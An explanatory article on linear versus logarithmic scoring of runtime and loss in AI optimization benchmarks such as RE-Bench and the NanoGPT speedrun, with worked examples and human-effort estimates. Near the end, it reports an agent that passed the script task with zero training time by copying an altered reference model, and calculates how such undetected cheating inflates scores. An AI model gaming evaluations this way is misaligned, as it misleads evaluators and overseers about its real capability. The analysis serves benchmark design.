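# Logarithmic and linear scales for scoring runtime and loss in AI optimization tasks

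## How a runtime or a loss becomes a score between 0 and 1

In an optimization task, an AI agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output, receives a working program and a limited time to improve it. The grader then measures the result, such as the new program's runtime in seconds or the error of the model it trains. Many other tests of AI systems mark answers right or wrong against a key, but an optimization task can't have one because in most cases nobody knows the best possible value.

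*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks of this kind, drawn from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. In one, the agent has eight hours to speed up a simulation of air flowing around an airfoil. The new program must complete all 250 iterations and write five full snapshots of the flow, or it earns nothing, however fast it is. Correctness does little to distinguish the 16 agents compared, since each produced correct programs on 26 to 32 of the tasks. The number of tasks on which an agent at least doubled the speed varied more, from 8 to 23, so the benchmark needs a rule for turning the size of a speedup into credit.

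### What the tasks measure

The *raw metric* is the number a task measures directly. Three raw metrics are common, and a lower value is better for each.

Runtime is the time a program takes to run, usually in seconds. Task designers decide which part of the work to time. For GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, Liu and colleagues time the simulation but not the compiling or the preparation of inputs.

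Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that came next, averaged over a text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Error rate is the share of test cases a model gets wrong, so a model with 94% accuracy has an error rate of 6%.

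Two common measures of a gain in runtime are easy to confuse. The *speedup* is the starting runtime divided by the new runtime. The *runtime saving* is the fraction of the starting runtime that the new program removes, or 1 minus 1/speedup. A 2× speedup saves 50% of the time, 4× saves 75% and 8× saves 87.5%. The saving cannot exceed 100%, however large the speedup. Liu and colleagues use the saving as the score for each task and give zero to programs that are incorrect or no faster.

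### The two fixed points

A 41% saving in runtime may be excellent on one task and poor on another, depending on how much time could be saved. Most benchmarks therefore score each result against two fixed points. The *starting solution*, which is the working solution the agent receives, scores 0. The *reference solution*, which is a strong solution usually written by an expert, scores 1. A result's *normalized score* is the fraction of the distance from the starting solution to the reference solution that it covers. The score exceeds 1 if the agent beats the reference solution and falls below 0 if the agent makes the starting solution worse.

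In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose both points for 36 tasks. Their starting solutions are correct but slow or crude, as a first working version might be. A person wrote each reference solution, and the agent never sees it. On tasks about the speed of low-level software, the reference typically has to be at least ten times faster than the start, so that the agent has room to improve.

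Some benchmarks set the top of the scale at something other than expert performance. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 1 to a target that may be an idealized solution with access to information the agent lacks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses estimates of what current technology can attain, and the kind of estimate varies from task to task. According to the paper, its scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and are not percentages of human ability. The same caution applies to any normalized score, because 0.6 means 60% of the way to whatever target the designers chose.

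Results from different tasks need a common scale before they can be averaged. Suppose an agent cuts a runtime by 112 seconds on one task and a prediction error by 0.4 on another. The mean of 112 and 0.4 is meaningless, and it would grow almost a thousandfold if someone recorded the runtime in milliseconds. Metrics also differ in whether higher or lower values are better. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes results from machine-learning competitions to make them comparable across tasks. Zero on its scale is the score of a do-nothing submission, and the top is the threshold for a gold medal.

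### The formula

One formula covers both ways of scoring:

score = (φ(start) − φ(result)) / (φ(start) − φ(reference))

Here start, result and reference are the raw metrics of the three solutions, and φ is a transformation applied to each metric. The formula gives the *linear score* if φ leaves the metric unchanged and the *log score* if φ is the logarithm.

A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal distances. On a log scale, the step from 200 seconds to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 50, because both halve the runtime.

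The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the log score can be shortened to ln(start/result) / ln(start/reference), where ln is the natural logarithm. Any other base gives the same score, because changing the base multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Changing the unit from seconds to minutes changes neither the log score nor the linear score.

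Replacing accuracy with error rate can change the log score but not the linear score. If a model improves from 80% to 86% accuracy and the reference has 90%, the linear score is 0.60, whether it is computed from the accuracies or from the error rates of 20%, 14% and 10%. The log score is 0.61 from the accuracies but 0.51 from the error rates. It changes because a logarithm depends on where zero lies, and zero accuracy is a 100% error rate.

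For this reason, some benchmarks subtract a *floor*, the raw metric value that the designers consider the best possible, and then take the logarithm of the difference. For a loss, this difference is called the *excess loss*. For runtime, the usual floor is 0 seconds, so there is nothing to subtract.

### One result on two scales

Take a script that starts at 272 seconds, with a reference solution that needs 94. An agent gets it down to 160 seconds.

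On the linear scale, the agent removes 272 − 160 = 112 seconds and the reference removes 272 − 94 = 178. The score is 112/178, or about 0.63. On the log scale, the agent's speedup is 272/160 = 1.70× and the reference's is 272/94 = 2.89×. The score is ln 1.70 / ln 2.89 = 0.531/1.063, or about 0.50.

The table adds some other runtimes for the same script.

| Runtime | Speedup | Runtime saving | Linear score | Log score |
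|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 0.91× | −10% | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| 272 s (starting solution) | 1.00× | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 183 s | 1.49× | 33% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 160 s | 1.70× | 41% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 94 s (reference solution) | 2.89× | 65% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 47 s | 5.79× | 83% | 1.26 | 1.65 |

Between the two fixed points, the log score is always lower than the linear score. Each second saved early on is a smaller proportional reduction in runtime, so it adds less to the log score than a second saved near the reference. Past the reference, the log score is higher. An agent that halved the reference time would get 1.26 on the linear scale and 1.65 on the log scale. Even a runtime of zero would give this script a linear score of only 272/178, or 1.53, while the log score gains another 0.65 with every further halving.

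Linear and log scores differ more when the ratio between the starting value and the target is larger. Wang and colleagues give an example from a weather-estimation task, where the error is 1.786 for the starting solution, 1.390 for a reimplementation of a published method, and 1.156 for the target. Their linear formula gives the published method about 0.63, the same as the 160-second script. A log score on the same errors, with a floor of zero, would give the method 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the script. The method's two scores are close because the starting error is only about one and a half times the target, and a logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short range. If the reference is ten times as fast as the start, as in many of the AutoLab tasks, a result halfway along the log scale has a linear score of 0.76. If it is 100 times as fast, the linear score is 0.91.

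The scores 0.63 and 0.50 describe the same measurement of the agent's progress on the script. The linear score, 0.63, means that the agent has removed 63% of the seconds that the reference removes. The logarithmic score, 0.50, means that the agent is halfway to the reference in ratio terms, because it has achieved a 1.7× speedup and needs another 1.7×, from 160 seconds to 94, to match it. Someone who pays for machine time by the second may prefer the linear score, while someone who wants to know how much optimization work remains may prefer the logarithmic one, provided that equal ratios take similar amounts of work.

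### Linear and log scores in current benchmarks

Current benchmarks differ in how they convert a runtime or a loss into a score. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear scale. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent tunes hyperparameters, which are training settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate. The agent sees the result of a first run, makes five successive changes, and receives a score for the last one. The first run scores 0, and a result based on the original paper or code repository scores 1.

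Huai and colleagues then clip each score, setting anything below −1 to −1 and anything above 1 to 1. They do this because the two fixed points lie very close together on some tasks. If the first run reached 80.0% accuracy and the reference 80.2%, an agent that reached only 79.0% would score −5, which would lower its mean over 30 tasks by 0.17. With clipping, the mean would fall by only 0.03. That is a meaningful difference on a benchmark where the leading agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.41 in the main comparison. However, clipping hides how bad or how good an extreme result was. Three agents average exactly −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so each hit the lower limit on both, but the scores do not show how far below it they fell. Similarly, an agent that far surpasses the reference gets the same score of 1 as an agent that matches it.

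Other benchmarks use a logarithmic scale. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 machine-learning research tasks, takes the logarithm of the distance between a result and the best possible value. For accuracy, that distance is the error rate, so going from 90% to 99% earns as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. AIRS-Bench gives agents no starting solution. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst result any agent obtained, and 1 to the best published result. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used the AIRS-Bench formula to compare ways of choosing which experiments an agent should run. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, also takes logarithms on some of its tasks.

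Xu and colleagues use both scales in one benchmark. They score tasks with bounded quality metrics linearly and use logarithms where improvements often span orders of magnitude. On their log scale, matching the reference earns 0.5 instead of 1, so the 160-second script would get 0.25. A score of 1 would require a second 2.89× speedup on top of the reference's, for a runtime of about 32 seconds.

The raw metric can already contain a logarithm. Reports on language models often give perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next words the model chooses between. Suppose the loss starts at 4, the reference reaches 2 and an agent reaches 3. The linear score on the loss is 0.50. The corresponding perplexities are about 54.6, 7.4 and 20.1, and the linear score on those is 0.73. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) takes the logarithm of perplexity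 but leaves loss and success rates as they are, so the agent in this example would be halfway to the reference whether the task reported loss or perplexity.

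## Why the same absolute gain gets harder near the optimum

The *difficulty* of a gain is the effort it takes to achieve it from the current solution. Effort can mean a person's hours, an agent's running time, computing power or the number of steps an algorithm takes. The unit matters when checking whether equal ratios take similar effort, because a change that takes an engineer ten minutes may keep a cluster of chips busy for a week.

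The *log rule* is the assumption that each 1% cut in runtime takes the same number of hours, however fast the program already is. Under this rule, progress on a log scale is proportional to the hours spent, but each second saved takes longer to achieve as the program gets faster. A 1% cut saves 2 seconds when the program takes 200 seconds and only 1 second when it takes 100, so the hours needed to save a second double each time the runtime halves.

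A linear score matches effort only if every second takes the same amount of work to remove. This is true of a program with twenty needless one-second pauses, where removing the last pause takes no more work than removing the first. But most improvements to programs and models do not work like this.

### Power laws

Language models reach a lower loss when developers train them at a larger scale, and the loss usually follows a power law, as ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's parent company, notes in *EdgeBench* (2026). A common form is:

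loss = E + A · C^(−α)

The excess loss, which is the loss above the floor E, equals A · C^(−α). Here C is the compute, or the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. E is hard to estimate. Halving the excess loss requires multiplying C by 2^(1/α).

For example, if α = 0.25, each halving of the excess loss needs 2^4 = 16 times as much compute. If one unit of compute gives an excess loss of 0.8, it takes 16 units to reach 0.4, 256 to reach 0.2 and 4,096 to reach 0.1. With α = 0.1, each halving would need 1,024 times as much compute.

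Equal absolute gains on this curve require very different amounts of compute. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 0.7 extra units, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 3,840, more than 5,000 times as much. A linear score gives both gains the same credit. A log score on the excess loss gives the later gain about five times as much credit, which is still far less than the difference in compute. This is because, under a power law, log progress is proportional to the logarithm of compute, not to compute itself.

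Agents' progress over time can have a similar shape. ByteDance Seed ran five models on 134 long tasks for 12 hours each and found that the average score S after time t closely fits this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^k)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and k sets how steep the curve is. Late in a run, the remaining gap to S_max shrinks roughly as the power law t^(−k). With k = 1, each halving of the gap takes twice as long as the one before, so an agent gets halfway to S_max at t_mid, three-quarters of the way at three times t_mid, and seven-eighths at seven times t_mid.

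This result is about averages, and on single tasks ByteDance Seed saw long plateaus and sudden jumps. Each task also has its own scoring rule, so the curve doesn't show how raw runtimes or losses fell.

### Optimizers that remove a constant fraction of the error

The log rule holds exactly for some algorithms. Gradient descent, the basic method for training models, repeatedly adjusts a parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss ½x² has its minimum at x = 0, and its slope at x is x. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces x with x − 0.1x, or 0.9x, which removes 10% of the remaining distance to the optimum.

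If each step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the optimum, then from a distance of 100 the first step gains 10 and the 22nd gains about 1.1, though both take the same computation. Halving the distance takes ln 2 / ln(1/0.9), or about 6.6 steps, whether from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1, because each step lowers the logarithm of the distance by the same amount.

A log score has to use the logarithm of the distance to the optimum rather than of the raw loss. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 2, the current loss is 3, and each halving of the excess loss takes the same work. Two halvings bring the loss to 2.5 and then to 2.25. The natural logarithm of the raw loss falls by 0.18 the first time and 0.11 the second, so a score based on it would give less credit for the same work.

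Real training is also noisier than this example because models usually learn from small random samples of data. The error can then shrink in proportion to 1/n after n steps, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Each halving of the error then doubles the total number of steps required.

### Speedups that multiply

In code optimization, gains are proportional because the time to train a model is the number of training steps multiplied by the seconds per step. If one change cuts the number of steps by 20% and another cuts the time per step by 20%, a 100-second run falls to 64 seconds. Each change gives a 1.25× speedup in either order, but the first saves 20 seconds and the second saves 16. Five independent changes of this size would save about 20, 16, 13, 10 and 8 seconds.

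A log score gives a change the same credit whenever the engineer makes it, while a linear score gives the same change more credit if it comes earlier, which is hard to defend if the score is meant to reflect difficulty.

However, this argument shows only that log progress is proportional to the number of changes. It is proportional to effort only if changes of equal size take equal work, but engineers tend to make the large, easy changes first. The changes must also be independent. Storing the result of a slow calculation and making that calculation faster both reduce the time spent on it, so doing both gives less than the product of the two speedups.

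### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law covers the case where part of a program stays as slow as it was. If a fraction p of the runtime becomes s times as fast, the whole program's speedup is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

For example, a program might spend 80 seconds on a simulation loop and 20 on loading data. If an engineer repeatedly halves only the loop's time, the total falls from 100 seconds to 60, 40, 30 and 25. The whole program's speedup from each halving shrinks from 1.67× to 1.5×, 1.33× and 1.2×.

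Halving the total runtime from 100 seconds to 50 requires cutting the loop from 80 seconds to 30, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. Halving the total again, to 25 seconds, requires cutting the loop to 5 seconds, a further speedup of 6 times. A third halving is impossible because loading the data takes 20 seconds. Equal ratios therefore get harder too, and a log score on the total runtime gives too little credit for the later work because it rewards each halving equally.

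The limit lasts only until someone speeds up the slow part. Once the loop takes 5 seconds, a good engineer will move on to the 20 seconds of loading. The same thing happens in organizations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became a bottleneck after AI sped up coding.

The table compares the effort for three successive halvings under each mechanism, with the numbers used above.

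| Mechanism | Quantity halved | Effort for the three halvings | Log progress proportional to effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.25 | Excess loss | 15, 240 and 3,840 units of compute | No, only to the log of effort |
| Optimizer that removes 10% of the error per step | Distance to the optimum | 6.6 steps each time | Yes |
| Independent 20% cuts | Runtime | 3.1 changes each time | Yes, if each change takes equal work |
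| Amdahl's law, 20 of 100 seconds untouched | Runtime | 1.4 doublings of the loop's speed, then 2.6, then impossible | No |

### What 1% has cost in the NanoGPT speedrun

Few optimization problems have a public record of both the gains and the human work behind them. The best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

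Since early 2025, progress has been fairly steady in proportional terms. A follow-up METR published in July 2026 found that training time fell by 57% between record 19, in January 2025, and record 82, in April 2026. The average reduction was about 1.3% per record, and no single contribution reduced training time by more than 8%.

Progress paused at times. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 account by one of the contestants, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds through 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and 4 seconds by the contestant's rough estimates. Amdahl's law would predict a slowdown if everyone had kept working on one part of the program, but the contestants moved on to different parts. METR reports that the early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture,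 the middle ones from changes to its attention mechanism and the division of work between GPUs, and later ones increasingly from changes to the optimizer and low-level code.

To estimate how much work these gains took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated 142 hours for gains that add up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind every record from its code changes and discussion. Those estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

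The price showed no clear trend as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. METR expresses this with a model of research from economics:

(growth rate of A) = R · A^(−β)

A is the program's speed and R is the research effort. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the effort needed for the next 1% gain in speed. If β were 0, the effort would stay the same, which is the log rule. METR's data give a β of about 0 over this one doubling, though METR doubts β would stay near 0 over a wider range.

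There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the 16 hours:

- The two estimates are not independent. METR multiplied the model's hours by 1.58 to match what the contributors reported for the same six records, so the agreement between 14 and 16 is partly built in. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model guessed about 7.
- Individual records varied widely. By the contributors' own estimates, the six cost between 4 and 53 hours per 1%, so a steady price is at best an average over many changes.
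- The figure leaves out a lot of thinking. One contributor reported about 500 further hours of background work over a year, spread across 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, which is more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average.

The contributors said that the remaining ideas had become harder to find but their tools and intuition had improved, and that these two changes roughly cancelled out, so each 1% gain kept taking about the same effort. If so, the log rule describes skilled people who keep learning, and a newcomer starting at record 78 might find each 1% much harder to achieve.

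The cost of a 1% improvement rose over the contest. METR estimates that it was only about $200 before record 19. Most early records used or adapted techniques that others had already developed, and METR's hours don't include that earlier work. By these estimates, about a fifth of the contest's 1,650 hours went into the first 14× speedup, and the other four-fifths went into the remaining 2.3×.

If the first record scores 0 and record 82 scores 1, record 19 has a linear score of 0.96 and a log score of 0.76, although reaching it took 20% of the work. Both scales greatly overstate the share of the work needed to reach the early records, but the log scale overstates it much less.

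A 1% gain was 27 seconds at the first record's time of 45 minutes, but only 0.86 seconds at record 78's time of 85.56 seconds. If the log rule had held throughout, saving a second would have become 32 times as expensive. But the price of a 1% gain also rose about twelvefold, from $200 to $2,400, so the price of saving a second rose almost 400 times, from roughly $7 to $2,800.

A gain in seconds means little without the starting time. Jin, Hendryx and Nath report in *Progress over Points* (2025) that their AI system beat the standing record by 3 seconds. Runs took about 175 seconds at the time, so the gain was a little under 2%. The same 3 seconds would have been 0.1% of the first record's time and 3.5% of record 78's.

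### What agents' time has bought

Agents working on the same program do not seem to follow the log rule. METR started six models from record 78 and spent up to $10,000 per model on usage and GPU time. For the newer models, the speedup grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar gain. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, finished with programs about 1.5% and 1% faster than record 78. METR observed that agents pursued easy gains such as hyperparameter tuning early on and rarely tried anything ambitious after that.

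The AI company Prime Intellect has run agents for longer on another track of the contest, where the raw metric is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents started at 3,290 steps without access to the internet. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours and 2,726 by the end of an 8.7-day run. It cut 280 steps (8.5%) on the first day and 284 more (a further 9.4%) over the next 7.7 days. A linear and a log scale would both give about the same credit for the first day as for the 7.7 days after it. The step count changed too little for the choice of scale to matter, and neither scale shows how much progress had slowed.

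Claude Opus 4.8 slowed down less sharply, cutting the steps by 3.3% in its first day and by another 5.1% over the next two. Results also vary a lot between runs of the same model, and Prime Intellect extended only the promising ones.

Near the frontier, even small gains can take a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on the same track, in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and used some 14,000 GPU hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

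### Anthropic's hours for each speedup

A different check comes from Anthropic, which estimates the human effort required for some of the optimization tasks it gives its models. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the core arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 equates a 4× speedup with about 1 hour of human effort and a 200× speedup with about 8 hours. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 also equates a 300× speedup with 40 hours.

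The table converts these into scores, taking 300× as the reference solution and assuming a kernel that starts at 300 seconds.

| Human effort | Share of 40 hours | Speedup | Runtime | Linear score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 4× | 75 s | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 8 hours | 0.20 | 200× | 1.5 s | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 300× | 1 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear score gives three-quarters of the credit for the first hour and almost none for the last 32. The log score tracks effort better up to 200×, because the time per doubling of speed rises only modestly, from about half an hour in the first hour to about 1.2 hours between 4× and 200×. Between 200× and 300×, however, it jumps to about 55 hours per doubling, and the log score gives only 0.07 for 80% of the work.

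One would expect this jump near the limits of the chip, or where part of the program is hard to improve. The hours are round estimates, though, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

Anthropic's other main speedup task is to rewrite code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026.

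Estimates of the human hours needed for a 52× speedup, extrapolated from the hours needed for 4×, depend heavily on the scale. On a log scale, 52× is 2.85 times as far from the starting code as 4× is (ln 52 / ln 4 = 2.85), which would give 11 to 23 hours. Treating effort as proportional to the speedup itself would give 52 to 104 hours. Treating it as proportional to the runtime saving, which rises only from 75% to 98%, would give 5 to 10 hours.

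I would not trust any of these numbers very far. Anthropic gives no human time for anything above 4× on this task, so they are all extrapolations from a single point. The kernel estimates show how badly the log rule can fail near a limit, and nobody has said where the limit is for this task. Anthropic also describes the task as having many possible improvements of widely varying size, which makes it less likely that each doubling takes the same amount of human time.

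The speedups depend on the hardware. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, and repeated them on a single type. Mythos Preview's average rose to 60.81×, from the 51.91× Anthropic had given in that model's system card. Opus 4 went from 2.99× to 3.95×, almost exactly at the 4× mark. A log scale reduces the effect of the change for Mythos Preview, so the log rule would now give 12 to 24 hours instead of 11 to 23.

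### How poor the starting code is

A 4× speedup takes an estimated 1 hour on Anthropic's kernel and 4 to 8 hours on its training code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, at 16 hours per 1%, it would take about 2,200 hours from any record after the 19th, if that rate held throughout. The tasks differ in many ways, and an important one is how much waste the starting code contains. By that stage of the speedrun, the NanoGPT contestants were using techniques that other people had already spent thousands of hours developing.

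Anthropic likewise notes that the size of the 52× speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. It considers comparisons between models, and with a skilled person on the same task, more informative than the multiple itself.

A log scale does not remove this dependence. In the earlier example, an agent that cut a script's runtime from 272 seconds to 160 had a log score of 0.50 against a reference of 94 seconds. Suppose the task designers had instead supplied a version with an obvious flaw that made it ten times slower, so it started at 2,720 seconds. An agent that fixes the flaw and then does the same work as before scores ln(2,720/160) / ln(2,720/94), or 0.84. An agent that only fixes the flaw scores 0.68. The linear scores would be even higher, at 0.97 and 0.93.

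The log rule fails here because the first factor of ten takes almost no effort. Many AutoLab tasks could have the same problem because their starting solutions are deliberately crude. How serious it is depends on whether the first few doublings take real work or only require removing a planted flaw. Designers could find out by recording how long the expert who wrote the reference solution took to reach a few intermediate levels of performance.

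The NanoGPT contest started from much better code. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong analysis, notes that the original 2024 program already used highly optimized software. Nearly all of the later speedup came from doing less arithmetic, and everything else contributed only about 1.1×. If the contest had begun with the code OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, the early gains would have looked far larger. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training is now 707 times as fast as in 2019 on the same hardware. The natural logarithm of 707 is 6.6, compared with 3.4 for the contest's 31× speedup, so the same program shows almost twice as much log progress when measured from the older code.

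## How RE-Bench's log scoring shifts credit between agents

The 272-second script in the earlier examples comes from METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts. The script fine-tunes a language model; that is, it trains an existing model further on new data. The agent has to make the script run faster without changing what it does.

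METR's Neev Parikh explained the two fixed points in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The designer of each task also wrote its reference solution, typically over a few days to a week, while the human experts in the comparison had about eight hours. METR wanted early gains to be easy, so that weak agents would not all score zero, and strong agents to have room to keep improving. A log scale suits both aims because it gives less credit for the easy gains and leaves more room at the top of the scale.

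### Four tasks with a logarithm and three without

METR scores the two runtime tasks and two of the loss tasks on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows the ratio of the starting value to the reference value, after subtracting any floor.

| Task | Raw metric | Starting solution | Reference solution | Transformation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a fine-tuning script | Runtime | 272 s | 94 s | log(runtime) | 2.9 |
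| Speed up a GPU kernel | Runtime | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms | log(runtime) | 3.0 |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | Loss | 10.5 | 2.8 | log(loss − 1.5) | 6.9 |
| Build a language model without division or exponentiation | Loss | 7.64 | 4.6 | log(loss − 1.5) | 2.0 |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | Combination of loss and prediction error (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.84 | None | – |
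| Fine-tune GPT-2 into a chatbot | Win rate against two other models | 0.54 | 0.85 | None | – |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | Share of 175 problems solved | 0.00 | 0.13 | None | – |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The 1.5 in the loss tasks is a floor, and the next section covers how to choose one.

If the reference solution halves the runtime, a score of 0.5 requires a 29% cut under the rule in METR's repository, because two successive 29% cuts halve the runtime. A linear score would require a 25% cut. The logarithm is easy to miss. In the interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the score was a straight line between the two runtimes, so that 0.5 would mean cutting the runtime by a quarter, and Parikh said that was about right. Parikh may have been thinking of the normalization step, which comes after the logarithm and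 is linear.

METR could not have scored the Rust task by the logarithm of the share of problems solved, because that share starts at 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. It could have used the logarithm of the share left unsolved, but that share falls only from 100% to 87%, and logarithmic and linear scores are almost the same over such a short range.

RE-Bench scores the chatbot task linearly on win rate. Between the fixed points, the share of comparisons the model fails to win falls from 46% to 15%, a ratio of 3.1, slightly larger than on the runtime tasks. An agent whose chatbot wins 69.5% of the time is halfway between the fixed points and scores 0.50. Scored on the logarithm of the share not won, it would get 0.37. RE-Bench therefore gives more credit for early gains on this task than for proportionally similar gains on the fine-tuning script.

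### Credit for each second on the fine-tuning script

The next table divides the script's runtime into three stretches and shows how much credit each one earns.

| Runtime | Linear score | Log score | Seconds saved since the row above | Linear credit for them | Log credit for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 s (starting solution) | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| 180 s | 0.52 | 0.39 | 92 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
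| 94 s (reference solution) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 47 s | 1.26 | 1.65 | 47 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

On the log scale, the last 47 seconds earn more than the first 92. On the linear scale, they earn half as much.

Every second saved is worth 1/178, or 0.0056, on the linear scale. On the log scale, a second is worth about 0.0035 at the starting runtime, 0.0100 at the reference runtime and 0.0200 at 47 seconds. A second is worth the same on both scales at a runtime of about 168 seconds. An agent that stops at a slower runtime than that gets less credit for every second it saved than it would on the linear scale.

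Labenz suggested that doubling a score on RE-Bench is more than twice as impressive, and Parikh agreed because METR had built the tasks with easy gains at the start. If they are right, the log scale still gives too little credit for late progress, because it gives equal credit for both halves of the score even though the second half is harder.

An AI system has already reached the last row of the table. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut the script's runtime to 47 seconds in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning. The card gives the starting runtime as 300 seconds instead of 272, which makes the linear score 1.23 and the log score 1.60.

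The card also describes the result as double the human baseline score, which matches neither scale. A log score of 2 would require a runtime of about 29 seconds, and a linear score of 2 is impossible. "Double" probably refers to the speed, since 47 seconds is half of 94.

### Why the pattern holds on every task

The same pattern holds for any starting and reference runtimes. To prove this, let r be the starting runtime divided by the reference runtime, and let c = 1 − 1/r, the fraction of the starting runtime that the reference solution saves. For the script, r is 2.89 and c is 0.65.

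An agent with a linear score of x has removed a fraction cx of the starting runtime, so a fraction 1 − cx is left. Its speedup is 1/(1 − cx), and its log score is the logarithm of that speedup divided by the logarithm of the reference's speedup:

L(x) = −ln(1 − cx) / ln r

At x = 0, this gives 0. At x = 1, the fraction left is 1/r, which gives ln r / ln r = 1, so the two scores agree at both fixed points.

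Between and beyond those points, what matters is the slope of L, which is the log credit an agent gets for each extra bit of linear credit:

L′(x) = c / ((1 − cx) · ln r)

As x grows, 1 − cx shrinks, so the slope rises. A function with a rising slope is *convex*, meaning that its graph curves upward. If a straight line passes through two points of a convex curve, the curve lies below the line between those points and above it elsewhere. Here, the line through the two fixed points is the linear score.

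The log score is therefore lower than the linear score for every result between the starting solution and the reference, and higher for every result past the reference. It is also higher for results worse than the starting solution, where both scores are negative, so the log scale penalizes them less. The same proof applies to the loss tasks, with excess loss in place of runtime.

An agent that doubled the script's runtime to 544 seconds would score −1.53 on the linear scale and −0.65 on the log scale. One that halved it to 136 seconds would score 0.76 on the linear scale and 0.65 on the log scale. Doubling and halving change the log score by equal and opposite amounts, but on the linear scale, doubling loses twice as many points as halving gains.

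This difference in penalties should rarely matter in RE-Bench, because an agent that can time its own program can submit the starting solution if nothing it tries is faster. The agent cannot see its score on the task of predicting the best training settings, but that task's scoring does not use a logarithm.

### The ceiling on the linear score

The highest possible linear score is 1/c, which equals r/(r − 1). For the script, this limit is 1.53. The log score has no such limit, although the hardware will stop the gains at some point.

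Under linear scoring, the ceiling is lower on tasks with a larger ratio. If METR had scored the scrambled-embedding task linearly, an agent that reached the loss floor of 1.5 would have scored only 1.17. All progress beyond the reference would have added at most 0.17 to the score, which would have defeated METR's aim of leaving strong agents room to improve. That room matters more now than in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 passes about 97% of the time when the tasks are pass or fail, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*.

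Undetected cheating also does more damage because the score has no ceiling. On the script task, METR tests whether the program still produces the right trained model. Parikh described an agent that met the task's criteria with zero training time by copying over an altered version of the reference model.

If a trick like this brought the script's runtime down to 2 seconds and nobody noticed, the run would score 1.52 on the linear scale and 4.62 on the log scale. An agent that cheated in one run out of ten and scored 0 in the other nine would average 0.15 on the linear scale and 0.46 on the log scale. The log average is nearly as high as that of an honest agent that reaches 160 seconds every time.

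### How the ratio affects the gap

Between the two fixed points, the linear and log scores differ most where saving a second adds the same amount to both, which is where L′(x) = 1. The runtime at that point is the difference between the starting and reference runtimes divided by ln r. For the script, this is 178/1.063, or 168 seconds, which scores 0.59 on the linear scale and 0.46 on the log scale.

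The size of this largest gap depends only on the ratio r.

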